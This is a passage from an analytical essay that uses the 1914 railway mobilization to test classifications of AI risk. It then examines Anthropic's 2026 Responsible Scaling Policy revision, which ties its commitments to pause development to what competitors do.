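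Their first type is "diffusion of responsibility", where no institution is mainly responsible for the technology, and they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for it. They illustrate it with a story about a free program that predicts who will be arrested. Employers turn away the people it flags, some of those people steal because they can't find work, and the police, who use the same program, arrest them. The predictions come true partly because employers and police act on them. Fear of mobilization could work the same way, because a government that expected an attack called up its army and so made an attack more likely.

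The other types depend on what the technology's creators intended. Its effects may be bigger or worse than the creators expected, the creators may not care about the effects, or criminals or states may use it as a weapon. Where 1914 falls therefore depends on which technology is meant. No single institution created the system of rival mobilization plans across Europe, so that system comes under diffusion of responsibility. The German general staff created the plan to invade Belgium, so that plan comes under weaponization by a state.

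Even for Europe as a whole, "diffusion" is an awkward word, because historians can name most of the people who made the important decisions, and often the hour they made them. Several people were each responsible for part of the disaster, which is different from nobody being responsible for it.

Critch and Russell think a classification of risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would cover every risk without helping anyone. The table compares the schemes with this criterion in mind.

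| Scheme | Where 1914 falls | Remedy that follows | What is left of the railway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: accident, misuse and structure | Changed incentives and working trains, with misuse in Serbia and Belgium | Change incentives for all the powers together | A partial case of harm without malfunction |
| Clarke and Whittlestone: structure as a lens | Structural causes alongside blunders and aggression | Work on whichever cause mattered most | Railways may have added to the danger, but 1914 is not a third kind of risk |
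| Krueger: neither accident nor misuse | Leaders knowingly ran a risk under pressure | Outside rules that make recklessness costly | Pressure on leaders, but not blameless leaders |
| Legal scale of fault | Intent towards Serbia, mostly recklessness towards Europe | Hold individuals responsible | Little, because the scale leaves out other states' choices |
| Critch and Russell: accountability | Diffused responsibility for Europe's plans together, a state's weapon for the German plan alone | Coordination between powers, or limits on one of them | Depends on which technology one means |

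The events of 1914 are a poor example of the 2019 claim that a technology can do harm without misuse or malfunction, because they include two serious cases of misuse. They do support a weaker claim, that railways made things worse in a situation where some people also behaved badly. They give even less support to the idea that fast mobilization pushed peaceful governments into war. That might describe Russia at the end of July, but not Austria-Hungary at any point or Germany at the beginning of the month.

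In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe claims that nobody could have inferred the railway's strategic effects from the railways themselves. This holds under every reading in the table because it doesn't concern blame. Even if Germany's leaders wanted war from the start, how much the trains helped them depended on where the borders lay, how quickly Russia could assemble its army and which plans the staff had kept. The claim would fail only if railways had made no difference to strategy, which is hard to believe when the German plan relied on a head start of a few weeks.

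The commenter zeshen defended keeping the labels "accident" and "misuse" because they correspond to different remedies. Better safety rules can prevent people from mistaking a real gun for a prop, better laws might prevent school shootings, and better international relations might prevent wars. In 1914, the equivalent remedies would have been backup railway timetables, leaders held accountable for the risks they took, and a way for rival powers to stand down together. All three seem worth having, so there is little reason to insist on a single label for the war.

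### When rivals are the reason

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, pointed to its competitors when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the older versions as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. That commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

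In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the promises to delay explicitly depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In situations between these two, it does not promise to delay.

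News reports were therefore right that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. But Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

Its main argument is that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

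Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. The post called this combination a "structural challenge". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

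The argument about competitors is a one-agent test, and Anthropic thinks the risk passes it, meaning that one company's pause would do little to reduce the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five companies each run an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6 percent. If one company stops and the others carry on unchanged, that chance falls by nearly a fifth, to about 7.8 percent. For the pause to achieve nothing, the other four would each have to raise their own chance to about 2.5 percent, perhaps because they race harder or lose the benefit of the fifth company's research. Anthropic could be right that something like this would happen, but that is a forecast about how competitors would respond, and it doesn't follow merely from there being several of them.

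Part of Anthropic's record suggests that one company can influence others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so since. Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken their frameworks and use Anthropic as an excuse. But publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work, so companies that copied the policy might not copy a pause.

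Anthropic also claims to be unusual, in that the world would be worse off if it fell behind. This is compatible with its view that a unilateral pause would not help, but it conflicts with the avalanche picture, in which the particular hiker hardly matters. If a company believes its presence at the frontier makes a difference, it is harder for it to argue that holding back would have no effect.

Competition helps to explain the decision, but whether it excuses the decision is a separate question. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and says it will admit when those risks are high in absolute terms. If it then went ahead, it would be taking a known risk, so neither "accident" nor "negligence" on the legal scale would fit. Whether it was reckless would depend on whether the risk was justified, and one could cite competitors' behaviour as a justification.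 Anthropic says this has not happened, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, repeats that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Each company is presumably among the rivals the other has in mind. Both could be sincere and correct, but the excuse is weaker if everyone uses it. The governments of 1914 could also accurately point to one another, and historians have not usually excused them on that basis.

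The closest parallel to Anthropic's decision in the 1914 example is probably Moltke's decision in 1913, not the rush of the last week of July. Moltke expected France to fight whatever Germany did, so he dropped the eastern plan, which was useful only if France stayed out. Anthropic thought its competitors would probably carry on whatever it did, so it dropped a promise that it thought made sense only if they stopped. Both decided before any emergency, based on a forecast. But Anthropic kept the option of pausing and published its reasons, while Moltke gave up the plan itself and kept the change secret.

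Anthropic has also accepted some checks that Moltke never faced. If it relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high, it must publish a report that analyses those competitors and describes what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for an outside review. But the company still decides whether it has a significant lead, and that judgment determines whether the promise to delay applies.

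Williams and Freund came to see the change fairly favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honour. Their sharpest criticism is that a company that believes no company can act alone should push hard for rules that bind all of them. Within weeks of the change, they judged that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument called for.
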